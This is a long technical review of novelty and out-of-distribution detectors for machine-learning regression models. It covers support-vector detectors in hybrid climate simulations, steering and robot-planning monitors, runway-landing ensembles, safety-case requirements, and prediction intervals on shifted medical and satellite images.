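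The other detector is a one-class support vector machine. It maps each input x to a point φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions, then looks for a flat boundary that separates the training points from the origin by as wide a margin as possible. *Machine learning approaches for automatic cleaning of investigative drilling data* (2025) gives the problem as minimising

½‖w‖² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ − ρ

subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0. Here n is the number of training inputs, w sets the direction of the boundary and ρ its offset. Each ξᵢ measures how far a training input falls on the wrong side, and ν controls what share of them may do so.

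Nobody has to compute φ(x), because the method needs only a kernel, a function that gives the product φ(x)·φ(x′) directly. Sanford and colleagues used exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. The score of a new column is then

s(x) = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²),

where the weights αᵢ come from the minimisation. A high score means that the column is familiar, the reverse of a novelty score. A column far from all the training data scores almost zero, which is why a boundary between the data and the origin can identify novelty. If the weights were all equal, the score would rank columns just as kernel density estimation does. Most of the weights are zero, however, so the detector needs to compare a new column with only a small share of the training columns, called support vectors.

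The setting γ determines how close a column must be to a support vector to count as similar. Suppose each of the 79 temperatures has a standard deviation of 1. At the main setting, γ = 4/79, a column that differs from a support vector by half a standard deviation at every level has a kernel value of 0.37, and one that differs by a full standard deviation has a value of 0.02. At γ = 1/316, a full standard deviation would give a value of 0.78, so the detector would accept much larger departures.

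Sanford and colleagues set the cutoff at the lowest score of any training column, so neither detector flags any training data. The detectors differ only in how much of the space around the training data they accept.

### Seven simulations of a year

The table shows results from seven simulations. Each error is the root-mean-square difference, across the globe, between the run's time-averaged map and that of the 3 km simulation. Temperatures are for air at a pressure of 850 hPa, roughly 1.5 km up, and "water" is the total water vapour in a column of air.

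| Correction | Detector | Columns flagged | Temperature (°C) | Rain and snow (mm/day) | Water (kg/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 2.09 | 1.78 | 2.79 |
| Temperature, humidity | None | – | 1.86 | 1.43 | 3.31 |
| Temperature, humidity, wind | None | – | 2.43 (38 days) | 3.39 (38 days) | 5.33 (38 days) |
| Temperature, humidity | Support vector, temperature | 2.5% | 1.97 | 1.49 | 3.65 |
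| Temperature, humidity, wind | Box, temperature | 35.7% | 5.15 | 3.57 | 10.14 |
| Temperature, humidity, wind | Support vector, temperature | 40.0% | 1.58 | 1.40 | 2.66 |
| Temperature, humidity, wind | Support vector, temperature and humidity | 50.7% | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.37 |

With wind corrections and no detector, the simulation crashed after 38 days. It completed the year with either kind of detector, but with the box, its temperature error was two and a half times that of the uncorrected model. With a support vector machine, it did better than the uncorrected model on all three measures.

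The box and the temperature-only support vector machine flagged similar shares of columns, 36% and 40%, so the number of flags can't explain the difference. Timing seems to matter more. Before the crash, the air high above the equator had become too warm. The box flagged these columns only after a large error had developed. This prevented runaway warming, but the error persisted, and nearly every column near the equator remained flagged. The support vector machine with γ = 4/79 flagged columns early enough to prevent the large error.

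A support vector machine with the looser setting of γ = 1/316 behaved much like the box in this respect. The advantage therefore came from a tight boundary around the data, which a support vector machine can provide with well-chosen settings. These runs are direct evidence that the kind of detector matters, since a poor one can turn a crash into a year of badly wrong results. They are weaker evidence about convex hulls, which were not tested.

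Adding a detector to the correction that was already stable slightly increased all three errors. The temperature error rose from 1.86°C to 1.97°C, although the detector flagged only 2.5% of columns. Most of the corrections it removed may have been useful. But the difference is small, and a single pair of runs can't show whether it would recur.

Sanford and colleagues also replaced the on/off switch with gradual ones, which weaken the correction as a column approaches and passes the boundary. Six gradual versions gave temperature errors between 1.45°C and 1.61°C, little different from the sharp switch's 1.58°C. The cutoff mattered more, and the best results came from intermediate cutoffs that flagged roughly 40% to 60% of columns, far more than the 1% of ordinary inputs that users often let a detector flag.

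### The wind correction was upside down

In 2023, the team published a longer study that changes how these results should be read. Their software had applied the wind corrections in reverse vertical order, so the correction for the lowest level went to the highest and vice versa. Once they fixed this, the simulations with wind corrections remained stable, even without a detector.

The 2022 detector had therefore limited the damage from a software error that nobody knew about. This is an advantage of monitoring only the state of the atmosphere, which can be done without anyone knowing what has gone wrong. But the contrast between the box and the support vector machine came from a faulty correction, so the size of the benefit in 2022 is a poor guide to how much a detector would help a working correction.

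The new study set a harder test because, besides fixing the error, the team gradually reduced the corrections to zero over the top 25 levels, which also prevented some of the drift. They trained each correction four times from different random starting points, called seeds, because networks with similar accuracy on stored data can behave quite differently when run inside a climate model. The table gives the average error over the four seeds. "Upper air" is the temperature at 200 hPa, roughly 12 km up.

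| Correction and detector | Columns flagged | Upper air (°C) | Lower air (°C) | Rain and snow (mm/day) | Water (kg/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 2.48 | 2.09 | 1.78 | 2.79 |
| With winds, no detector | – | 3.30 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 3.40 |
| Box, temperature | 0.6% | 3.04 | 1.29 | 1.36 | 3.28 |
| Support vector, temperature | 5.0% | 2.84 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 3.36 |
| Support vector, temperature and humidity | 20.6% | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 2.38 |

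Without a detector, the correction improved predictions of lower-air temperature and precipitation but made those of upper-air temperature and water vapour worse than the uncorrected model's. Adding the best detector cut the error in upper-air temperature by 62% and in water vapour by 30%, and the corrected model then did better than the uncorrected one on all four measures. The detector made almost no difference to lower-air temperature.

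The box did no harm this time, but it rarely flagged anything. The support vector machine that checked only temperature was not much better, so the choice of inputs mattered at least as much as the choice of method. In one simulation, the upper air became 5°C to 10°C too warm, yet the temperature-only detector accepted most of the columns, presumably because temperatures vary so widely in ordinary weather. Adding humidity made the drift detectable. The study reports no run with a box that also checked humidity, so the effects of inputs and method can't be fully separated.

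The detector helped the worst seeds most. It reduced the worst seed's error by up to 60%, depending on the measure, while the best seed's error stayed low. The spread in water error between seeds fell by about half. This protection against a bad seed may matter more than the average improvement to someone who has to choose one trained network without knowing how it will behave over a simulated year. The result resembles the earlier ones for wafers and perovskites, where flags helped mainly with rare, large errors.

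The team also applied the detector to stored results from three simulations without letting it switch off the correction. After 16 weeks, the seed with the highest water error had about twice as many novel columns as either the best seed or the uncorrected model. Researchers could use a rising share of flags as a sign that a simulation is drifting, even without a 3 km simulation for comparison. Three runs are too few to show how reliable this sign is, and the detector also flagged about a quarter of the columns in the uncorrected model.

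However, the detector roughly doubled the computing time per step, partly because it compared each column with about 16,000 support vectors. It also flagged 2.6% of the reference columns that the team had held out of training. This check would miss other false alarms, because a single year of training data can't include every realistic kind of weather. Temperature errors were generally lowest when the detector flagged about 20% of columns, and water errors when it flagged about 60%, so no single cutoff was best for both.

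Both studies tested the detectors on the same simulated year that supplied the training data. They show that a detector can keep a simulation close to a known climate, but they don't test it in a different climate.

### Why a flag is worth more here

A climate simulation has a fallback that works for every input. If the detector wrongly rejects a good correction, the column evolves by ordinary physics for 15 minutes and can receive a correction at the next step. In the reactor, a rejected prediction could leave the operator with no estimate of the fuel temperature during an accident. The climate model's fallback explains how a detector that rejects a fifth or even half of the corrections can still improve the overall result.

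Accepting a bad correction, on the other hand, affects every later step. A year contains about 35,000 steps, and winds carry errors from one column to the next, so an early flag can prevent many later errors as well as the immediate one.

Novelty and error are also more closely connected here than in most other settings. A factory's sensor readings can become unusual for reasons unrelated to the regression model, but in the climate simulation the network's own mistakes help to create the unusual inputs. A novel column is therefore often a sign of errors that have already occurred, which may be why the share of flags rose most in the simulation with the worst seed. This also suggests that a flag will help less with a correction that is wrong in familiar conditions and doesn't push the atmosphere towards unfamiliar ones.

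The studies measure the accuracy of whole simulations and don't report whether individual flagged corrections were worse than accepted ones. A climate modeller cares about the overall result, but a better simulation doesn't prove that most flags were right, because removing a few disastrous corrections could outweigh the loss of many good ones.

### Asking the network how wrong it is

In the closest successor, *Beyond the Training Data*, Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulations from one climate model to predict the effects of rising and sinking air in storms, then installed it in another model, ICON. A second set of outputs predicts the size of the network's error. When the predicted error is high, the system relies more on ICON's conventional storm scheme.

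It does this by ranking each predicted error against those on validation data, which gives a percentile q from 0 to 100. The weight on the network is 1 if q is below a lower limit p₀, 0 if it is above an upper limit p₁, and

λ = 1 − (q − p₀)/(p₁ − p₀)

in between. With limits of 10 and 60, a prediction at the 35th percentile gets half the weight and the conventional scheme gets the other half. Unlike a novelty score, the predicted error can also be high in familiar conditions that are hard to predict, such as moist tropical air. The network learns it from past errors, much as the turbine networks learned their confidence values.

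The table shows the error in average precipitation at each latitude, in millimetres per day, compared with observations.

| Scheme | One year | 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.491 | 0.382 |
| Network alone | 0.600 | 0.459 |
| Mixed, limits of 10 and 60 | 0.387 | 0.380 |

The mixture was clearly better than either scheme alone over one year, but its advantage over the conventional scheme almost disappeared over 20 years. Heuer and colleagues had chosen these limits because they gave the lowest precipitation error in the one-year runs, which probably made the one-year result look too good. They caution that conclusions from such short runs may not be robust. The comparison with the network alone is also imperfect, because the network in the mixture was trained further to conserve energy, mass and momentum.

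The average weight on the network in ICON was 0.67, but it would have been 0.35 if the predicted errors had followed the same distribution as in validation. The network therefore predicted smaller errors in an unfamiliar climate model than it had in validation. ICON may contain more of the calm conditions that are easy to predict, but Heuer and colleagues acknowledge that the network may be overconfident on out-of-distribution inputs. They also suggest that the separate detector in the 2023 study might be more reliable on such inputs, though their own method is easier to use.

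Mixing did not keep the simulations stable either. The original versions failed after one and a half to three years. The simulations lasted the full 20 years only after Heuer and colleagues retrained the networks with random noise added to the inputs, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes. The noise also stabilised the network when it ran alone, so it contributed more to stability than the confidence estimate did.

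### Stable without a detector

Other recent work suggests that better networks can remove part of the problem that novelty detection was meant to solve. In *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested six network designs, five of them inspired by the winners of a public competition, inside a climate model with a very coarse grid. They could reproduce stable simulations with several quite different designs. They varied the networks' inputs, scaling and training objectives, but didn't include a separate novelty detector. Giving the networks more input variables still made some simulations fail completely, even though it improved every design's results on stored data.

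Learned nudging has also spread to other climate models. In *Retrofitting Earth System Models with Cadence-Limited Neural Operator Updates*, Bora, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on two years of simulations pulled towards a reconstruction of the observed weather. They add the correction directly to the physics, with no factor to switch it off, and report simulations that stay stable for several years. In *Applying corrective machine learning in the E3SM atmosphere model in C++ (EAMxx)*, Donahue, Wu and colleagues (2026), some of them from the institute behind the 2022 study, adapted the corrective method to a different atmosphere model.

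A model that is stable in today's climate may not be stable in a warmer one, which is the case that matters most for long-term projections. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) calls it an open question whether machine-learning models can stay stable and physically credible under sustained out-of-distribution conditions. In one encouraging result, PNNL (2026), a US national laboratory, reports that a learned scheme for clouds and storms kept its accuracy when tested with sea surface temperatures raised by 4°C, although its training data included no warm climate.

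A detector trained on today's temperatures could flag many columns in such a world and discard corrections that were still good. It could also distort the projected change in climate. Heuer and colleagues note that as the climate warms, their system may rely more on the conventional scheme, which has different biases from the network. Suppose the network makes a region 0.2°C too warm and the conventional scheme makes it 0.5°C too cold. If the detector leaves the network on in today's climate but switches it off in a warmer one, the simulation will understate the region's warming by 0.7°C, even if neither scheme's bias has changed.

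## Steering and landing from camera images

The best climate detector checked 158 numbers for each column of air, and each was a temperature or a humidity. Even a small grey camera image of 60 by 160 pixels contains 9,600 numbers, and most of them have nothing to do with where a car should go. With that many dimensions, nearly every new image lies outside the convex hull of the training images, so the hull can't be used to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

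Ordinary distance has a different problem because it treats all pixels alike. Suppose the sky fills the top half of such an image and brightens by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean squared difference between the two images is 0.02. If instead a lane marking 3 pixels wide and 30 pixels tall moves sideways by its own width, 180 pixels change by 0.5 each and the mean squared difference is only 0.0047. The change in the sky counts about four times as much, although only the marking should affect the steering.

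### Reconstruction error as a novelty score

Many image detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its first half, the encoder, compresses an image x into a short list of numbers called a code. Its second half, the decoder, turns the code back into an image x′. The code is too short to store every pixel, so the network has to rely on patterns that recur in the training images, such as a grey road between two verges. An image without those patterns should come out badly. The novelty score is the reconstruction error, usually the mean squared error

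(1/K) Σₖ (xₖ − x′ₖ)²,

where K is the number of pixels.

The earlier example of height and arm span shows how this works with two inputs. If the code is a single number, the best linear autoencoder stores the average of the two standardised values and returns it for both. The tall person with short arms, at (1.5, −1.5), comes back as (0, 0), with an error of 2.25. The tall person with long arms, at (1.5, 1.5), comes back unchanged, with an error of zero. For these two people, the score agrees with Mahalanobis distance. But a person at (10, 10), ten standard deviations above average in both, also comes back unchanged. This person fits the rule the autoencoder learned, so the error is zero even though nobody like this was in the training data.

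Simple images cause a related failure. An autoencoder that can reconstruct a busy street may reconstruct a blank wall with even less error, even though no blank walls were in its training data. Conversely, a familiar street full of leaves and shop signs may have a high error because it contains more detail than the autoencoder's compressed code can hold.

### Keeping only what the steering network uses

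Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, tried to remove the irrelevant detail before computing a novelty score. (This is a different Chen from the one in the reactor studies.) Their regression model is a neural network that predicts a steering angle from an image of the road ahead. An earlier detector for a model race car applied an autoencoder directly to images of hallways, and its developers warned that the method would struggle in more varied surroundings.

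The new detector first runs the steering network, then uses a method called VisualBackProp to produce a mask, a grey image that is brightest where pixels contributed most to the predicted angle. An autoencoder compresses the mask to 16 numbers and reconstructs it from them. If the network finds none of the features it learned, the mask should be garbled and hard to reconstruct.

To check that the masks reflected something the network had learned, the team trained one steering network on real steering angles and another on random ones. Only the first produced masks that highlighted the edge of the road. The detector's scores therefore depend on the training outputs as well as the input images, because changing those outputs changes the masks used to compute the scores.

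The team also replaced mean squared error with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images. For patches x and y it is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)),

where μ is a patch's mean brightness, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance of the two patches. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. A value of 1 means that the patches are identical, and a low value indicates novelty.

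If a patch has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives a mean squared error of 0.01 and an SSIM of 0.98, ignoring SSIM's constants. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives the same mean squared error, but the SSIM falls to 0.67 because the noise disrupts the pattern within the patch. Chen and colleagues found almost the same contrast with a real photograph. Noise and extra brightness each produced a mean squared error of about 91, but the SSIM was 0.64 with noise and 0.98 with extra brightness.

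They trained the detector on 80% of a public data set from the online school Udacity, which has over 45,000 images from real drives in Mountain View, California. They then tested it on 500 of the remaining images and 500 from a model car on an indoor track. The average SSIM was about 0.7 for the Udacity images and close to zero for the indoor ones, and the detector flagged all 500 indoor images. Using masks with mean squared error separated the two groups less clearly, and using the original images was worse still.

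Telling a California road from an indoor track is an easy test. Detecting noisy images was harder because the lane markings were still visible in them. SSIM separated noisy images from clean ones to some extent, while mean squared error did not. The team shows this only in overlapping histograms and gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

More importantly, none of these tests checks the steering. Chen and colleagues say they do not try to determine whether the network's output is correct, and they note that it may be correct even for an image unlike the training data. They assume the network is accurate on familiar images and treat its output on others as untrustworthy. The 100% detection rate therefore shows only that the detector recognised the indoor track.

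### Teaching the detector about steering errors

A year later, the same team took the network's prediction errors into account in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2020). They argued that detectors based on similarity can flag unfamiliar images that the network handles well and accept familiar-looking images that it gets wrong.

The new detector receives the mask and ten numbers from the steering network's last hidden layer, which represent the predicted angle. It learns to predict the absolute error |y − p(x)|, where y is the human driver's steering angle and p(x) is the network's. An image counts as novel if its predicted error is above the 99th percentile of predicted errors for the training images. Like the confidence value in the turbine study, this score comes from labelled errors, so the detector is an error predictor despite its name.

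An error predictor needs examples of errors, and a well-trained network makes few on its own training data. The team dealt with this in two ways. They trained the detector alongside the steering network, so that it also saw the larger errors of the half-trained network. They also created wrong predictions with the fast gradient sign method, which changes an image x into

x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the steering network's loss and ∇ₓJ shows how the loss changes with each pixel. Every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction makes the error larger.

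Such tiny changes can matter because there are so many pixels. In a linear model with 9,600 inputs, each with a weight of 0.5 or −0.5, an attacker who moves every pixel by 0.001 in the worst direction shifts the output by 4.8. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.05. Both change the image by a mean squared difference of one millionth, which would hardly affect a reconstruction error. In one of the team's examples, an attack with an ε of 0.001 changed a correct prediction of 0 degrees to 26 degrees, while the image looked the same to a person.

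Autoencoders could not tell the attacked images from the training data, and adding masks helped only partly. The new detector separated them clearly, and its predicted error rose with the actual error as the attack grew stronger. But it had trained on attacks of the same type, so the test doesn't show how it would respond to an unfamiliar type.

In a test more relevant to ordinary driving, the team gradually brightened the images, washing them out as strong sunlight might. The steering error and the detector's predicted error both grew, but the autoencoders' reconstruction errors barely changed. In the 2019 study, the team had counted SSIM's low sensitivity to brightness as an advantage because networks like theirs tend to tolerate brightness changes. The new result complicates that case, because a measure that is insensitive to a kind of change is useful only if the regression model is insensitive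 to it too.

The follow-up also compared detectors on three driving data sets, training on one and testing on another. Most detectors flagged either every image in the other data set or none. In a clear case of the blank-wall problem, an ordinary autoencoder trained on the Udacity roads reproduced the plainer indoor images better than its own training images, so it flagged none of them. In another pairing, a detector that combined masks with a variational autoencoder, which learns a smooth probability distribution over its codes, flagged only 5% of the indoor images.

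Chen and colleagues had steering angles for all three data sets but reported only whether the detectors recognised the foreign images. Their evidence that the score follows steering error comes from images they altered themselves.

### Warning before the car leaves the road

A single steering error is hard to define. Two competent drivers may take the same bend at slightly different angles, and a small error on a straight road may correct itself a moment later. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) therefore judged a detector by whether it gave a warning before the car collided or left the road, the two kinds of misbehaviour they counted.

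Their detector, SelfOracle, monitors images from the car's centre camera and uses no information about the steering network. They tried several types of autoencoder and a recurrent network that predicts the current image from the preceding ones. SelfOracle tracks the reconstruction error over time, so it can respond to a worsening trend instead of a single odd frame.

To set the threshold, they fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the reconstruction errors from normal driving. They then chose the value that errors from this distribution would exceed with a small probability, such as one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Fitting a curve lets them set a threshold for errors rarer than any in the data, but its accuracy depends on how well the curve fits the largest errors.

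Such low rates are necessary because a camera produces many images. At ten images per second, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would mean 36 false alarms per hour, and one in 10,000 would mean about four. Successive images are similar, so the false alarms would tend to cluster, and a driver would notice fewer separate interruptions than these figures suggest.

Stocco and colleagues ran 72 simulations in Udacity's driving simulator, which they had modified to add rain, snow and changes between day and night. The steering networks had trained on none of these conditions. In one example, the reconstruction error rose moderately in light rain from its level in sunshine, and the car strayed from the centre of its lane. In heavy rain at night, the error passed the threshold and the car left the road.

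Across the simulations, SelfOracle predicted 77% of the misbehaviours up to six seconds in advance, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. It gave no warning of the other 23%. It scored about twice as high as DeepRoad, an earlier input check, on a measure that combines the share of misbehaviours caught with the share of alarms that are correct. During the longest warning, six seconds, a car at 50 km per hour would travel about 83 metres, which may be enough to brake or for an attentive driver to take over.

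This is much better evidence than recognising a foreign data set, because the detector had to predict a failure that matters. But the test conditions favoured it. Rain and darkness changed the images and also made the network steer badly, so novelty and failure tended to occur together. SelfOracle would have little to detect if the car misjudged a sharp bend in sunshine. The 1% false-alarm rate also covers only normal driving, so it excludes alarms in light rain that the car could have handled.

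According to *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), the main criticism of SelfOracle is that it uses no information about the steering network. Its autoencoder and the steering network share only their training images, so the method depends on the same images being difficult for both. The paper explores using the steering network's own uncertainty instead. *DeepGuard* (2021) links an autoencoder's warnings to safety guards that intervene while the car is driving.

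### Keeping a robot's plans familiar

Novelty detection can also influence a machine's actions before something goes wrong. In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) studied a simulated robot arm that arranges small grains, a rope or a cloth to match a picture of the goal. The arm relies on a world model, a network that predicts a compressed description of the scene after each action. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so errors can build up as they did in the climate simulations.

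Planning makes this worse. The planner tries many random sequences of actions, keeps those with the best predicted results, generates similar ones, and repeats. Among thousands of candidates, some will look excellent only because the world model is wrong about them, and the planner tends to choose these.

Jing and Boularias trained a variational autoencoder on the same scenes as the world model and added its reconstruction error to the cost of each plan:

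L = L_goal + w Σᵢ Rᵢ.

Here L_goal is the difference between the predicted final scene and the goal, Rᵢ is the reconstruction error of the scene predicted after step i, and w sets how heavily novelty counts. Suppose one plan has an L_goal of 1.0 and a total reconstruction error of 1, while a second has an L_goal of 0.6 and a total reconstruction error of 5. With w at zero, the planner chooses the second. With w at 0.25, the totals are 1.25 and 1.85, so it chooses the first. The planner has no threshold for rejecting plans, so a slightly unfamiliar plan can still be chosen if its predicted result is close enough to the goal.

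They measured success by the Chamfer distance, which compares two sets of points by how far each point lies from the nearest one in the other set. Lower values mean the final scene is closer to the goal.

| Task | w = 0 | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grains | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

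With the best weight for each task, the distance fell by 7% for grains, 27% for rope and 42% for cloth. These figures overstate the benefit, because Jing and Boularias chose the weights using the same results they report. A fixed weight of 0.25 would have reduced the distance by 7%, 18% and 42%. Each figure is an average over only five scenes. The cloth results rise and fall erratically as the weight increases, which suggests that they depend heavily on chance, and the improvement for grains is too small to mean much. Still, the planner did better with novelty than without it in 11 of the 12 settings that used it.

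Unlike the steering studies, this study tests whether paying attention to novelty changes the outcome of the task. Jing and Boularias deliberately used small training sets, with only 100 sequences of five images for the cloth. A world model trained on more data would have fewer gaps for the planner to exploit. They also acknowledge that the method discourages the robot from entering unseen states, which would be a handicap if the robot could reach the goal only through one.

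### What counts as out of distribution on a runway?

Valentin's master's thesis, *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2022), considers a network that uses camera images to estimate a landing aircraft's position relative to the runway. The network predicts the aircraft's sideways offset from the centre line, within 10 metres either way, and its rotation, within 15 degrees. It should reject images from outside these limits but cope with changes in light, weather and surroundings within them.

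Valentin asks what a detector should do with an ordinary runway image that has an eagle in one corner. If the training images contained no eagles, this one could not have come from the same distribution, yet the network should still be able to find the runway. He considers listing acceptable conditions instead, such as a clear sky and a certain altitude, but someone could always add another, and meeting them all would not guarantee a good prediction.

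He therefore calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer and redefines it in terms of whether the prediction is reliable. Under his definition, an image is in distribution if it has a true answer, the model's stated uncertainty is very likely to be accurate, and differently trained versions of the model give similar predictions. The eagle image would then probably be in distribution. Because the label depends on the model as well as the image, the same image could be in distribution for one training procedure and out of distribution for another.

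Nobody can check whether a stated uncertainty is accurate for a single new image, but a system can compare several networks' predictions for that image. Valentin proposes an ensemble of about five networks, each giving a predicted value and a standard deviation. The detector takes the network with the median prediction and sets a range of two standard deviations on either side of that prediction. It then calculates how much of the ensemble's combined probability lies outside the range, and flags the image if this exceeds 15%. If all five networks agree exactly, about 5% lies outside.

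Suppose each network has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and four of them predict an offset of 2 metres. If the fifth predicts 2.5 metres, about 7% of the probability lies outside the range and the system accepts the prediction. If the fifth predicts 4 metres, 23% lies outside and the system rejects it. If all five predict 4 metres when the true offset is 2, only 5% lies outside, so the system accepts a prediction that is wrong by 2 metres.

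Disagreement between the networks is therefore a better reason to doubt a prediction than agreement is to trust it. Valentin points out that linear models fitted to the same data tend to agree even far outside it, because they are all linear. He suggests giving the networks different structures, for example by changing the mathematical function applied by a different layer in each one. Networks that share fewer assumptions are less likely to make the same mistake, but he had not yet tested the proposed system.

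His tests of a model's uncertainty ranges are more immediately practical. The ranges may be too wide by day and too narrow at dusk, yet look accurate on average, which would be dangerous for an aircraft landing at dusk. He proposes testing each condition separately and estimates that this takes about 10,000 images per condition, for a test that allows a 10% margin and wrongly fails a good model less than 1% of the time.

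### What safety engineers ask for

Safety engineers start from the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, called its operational design domain. They then build a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe in that domain. If a car leaves the domain, the argument no longer applies, so someone or something has to notice. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives that role to out-of-distribution detection.

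They use road signs to show that the domain and the training data differ. For a car designed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the network may have seen too few examples to learn it. A third sign may be common in the training images, but the network may still not learn it because of how the engineers ran the training. A detector that looks only at inputs could flag the first sign and perhaps the second, but it has no basis for flagging the third.

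Hodge and colleagues want requirements that engineers can measure. A specification should state a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, rather than ask for "a robust OOD detector". It should also say what happens after an alarm, such as calling a human operator or switching to a slower but safer mode. The detector has to work fast enough for that response to be useful, yet very few studies report how long their detectors take to run, and fewer still consider the worst case.

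The review criticises researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A detector that is right 99% of the time may still fail in the 1% of cases that cause serious accidents. The review also describes a robot that learned to avoid obstacles in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under a black ceiling, but a general-purpose detector may flag the black ceiling as unfamiliar. The reviewers would like detectors to ignore such harmless differences, which was the purpose of the masks in the steering study.

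They also advise against choosing a detector by AUROC alone, because missing a dangerous input is usually worse than raising a false alarm. But too many false alarms slow the system down, and operators learn to ignore them.

Aviation regulators also want these checks. In its 2020 AI roadmap, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) aimed to approve systems that assist or work with humans by 2025 and fully autonomous commercial flights by 2035. According to Valentin, the main parts of EASA's guidance up to 2021 were an analysis of trustworthiness, assurance of the data and the learning process, explainability, and measures to reduce the remaining safety risk. In his view, it was still unclear in 2022 which technical methods could meet aviation's safety standards and work in practice. That year, the US Federal Aviation Administration published a report on landing with a single camera,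 which examined a network's position estimates and their stated uncertainty.

If a rule requires manufacturers to install a monitor, an inspector can verify that it is installed and meets its specified rates, but showing that it reduces harm takes separate empirical evidence. According to Hodge and colleagues, most research examines how unfamiliar data affect the machine-learning component, not how the effects spread through the whole system, and only limited work has verified detectors for such data in safety-critical settings.

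Safety depends on the whole system because the fallback can also cause accidents. Suppose a fleet of cars would have 100 crashes a year without a monitor. The monitor warns before 77 of them, which is SelfOracle's rate, and the fallback prevents 60% of those, or about 46. The monitor also raises 10,000 false alarms a year, each of which makes a car brake hard. If one in 500 of these stops causes a crash, the total falls to 74. If one in 200 does, the total rises to 104, and the fleet would be safer without the monitor, even though the monitor's detection rate is the same in both cases.

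## Medical and satellite images: when familiar-looking inputs give wrong answers

A network that misreads a heart scan can still return a plausible number, so nobody may notice the error. Some networks therefore also return a 90% prediction interval, which should contain the true value nine times in ten. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) tests whether these intervals still contain the true value that often when the images come from another hospital, another country or another moment in the heartbeat, and whether rejecting unfamiliar images restores the 90% coverage.

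### Images with a known shift

In each data set, a network predicts one number from a 64-by-64-pixel image. There are eight main data sets and four variants, most with roughly 6,600 to 20,600 training images. The table lists nine of the 12. The other three use synthetic pictures of chairs, and the network predicts the viewing angle.

| Data set | Number to predict | Training images | Test images |
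|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | Cells in a synthetic microscope image | 1 to 200 cells | The same |
| Cells-Tails | As above | 50 to 150 cells | 1 to 200 cells |
| Cells-Gap | As above | Below 50 or above 150 cells | 1 to 200 cells |
| Asset wealth | Wealth index of an area, from a satellite image | Some African countries | Other African countries |
| Heart volume | Volume of the left ventricle, from ultrasound | Heart contracted | Heart filled |
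| Brain tumour | Tumour pixels in an MRI slice | Random choice of scans | The remaining scans |
| Skin lesion | Lesion pixels in a close-up of skin | Austria | Australia |
| Cell nuclei | Nucleus pixels in stained tissue | Two collections | A third, prepared and stained differently |
| Buildings | Building pixels in an aerial image | Austin and Chicago | Rural Austria |

### Five kinds of interval

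Conformal prediction is the simplest method. It takes a network that returns only a number and measures its errors on validation images, which the network did not train on. If 90% of those errors are below 24, every new prediction gets an interval of 24 on either side.

The other methods allow the width to vary from image to image. In quantile regression, the network learns to output the two ends of the interval directly. A Gaussian network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and its 90% interval is μ ± 1.645σ. An ensemble consists of five networks trained separately, and its interval depends on how much their predictions differ. A Gaussian ensemble combines the last two ideas. Its mean μ̂ is the average of the five means, and its variance is

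σ̂² = (1/5) Σ [(μₘ − μ̂)² + σₘ²],

which adds the disagreement between the networks to the noise that each one estimates. If the means are 60, 62, 64, 66 and 68 and every σ is 4, the variance is 8 + 16 = 24. The interval is then 64 ± 8, compared with ± 6.6 for a single network.

Gustafsson and colleagues then calibrated all the intervals on the validation images. For an interval from L to U and a true value y, they calculated

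E = max(L − y, y − U),

which is positive if the interval misses y and negative if it contains it. For an interval from 80 to 100, a true value of 104 gives an E of 4, and a true value of 95 gives −5. They found the 90th percentile of E and moved both ends of every interval outwards by that amount, or inwards if it was negative. The adjusted intervals contain the truth for 90% of the validation images.

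Conformal methods are proven to have at least 90% coverage on new images if those images and the validation images are exchangeable, which holds when both are random draws from the same source. On the cell and chair images without a shift, all five methods had a coverage of 90% or 91%. But coverage fell to between 50% and 59% on Cells-Tails, and to between 60% and 80% on the heart images. No method reached 90% on any of the six real data sets.

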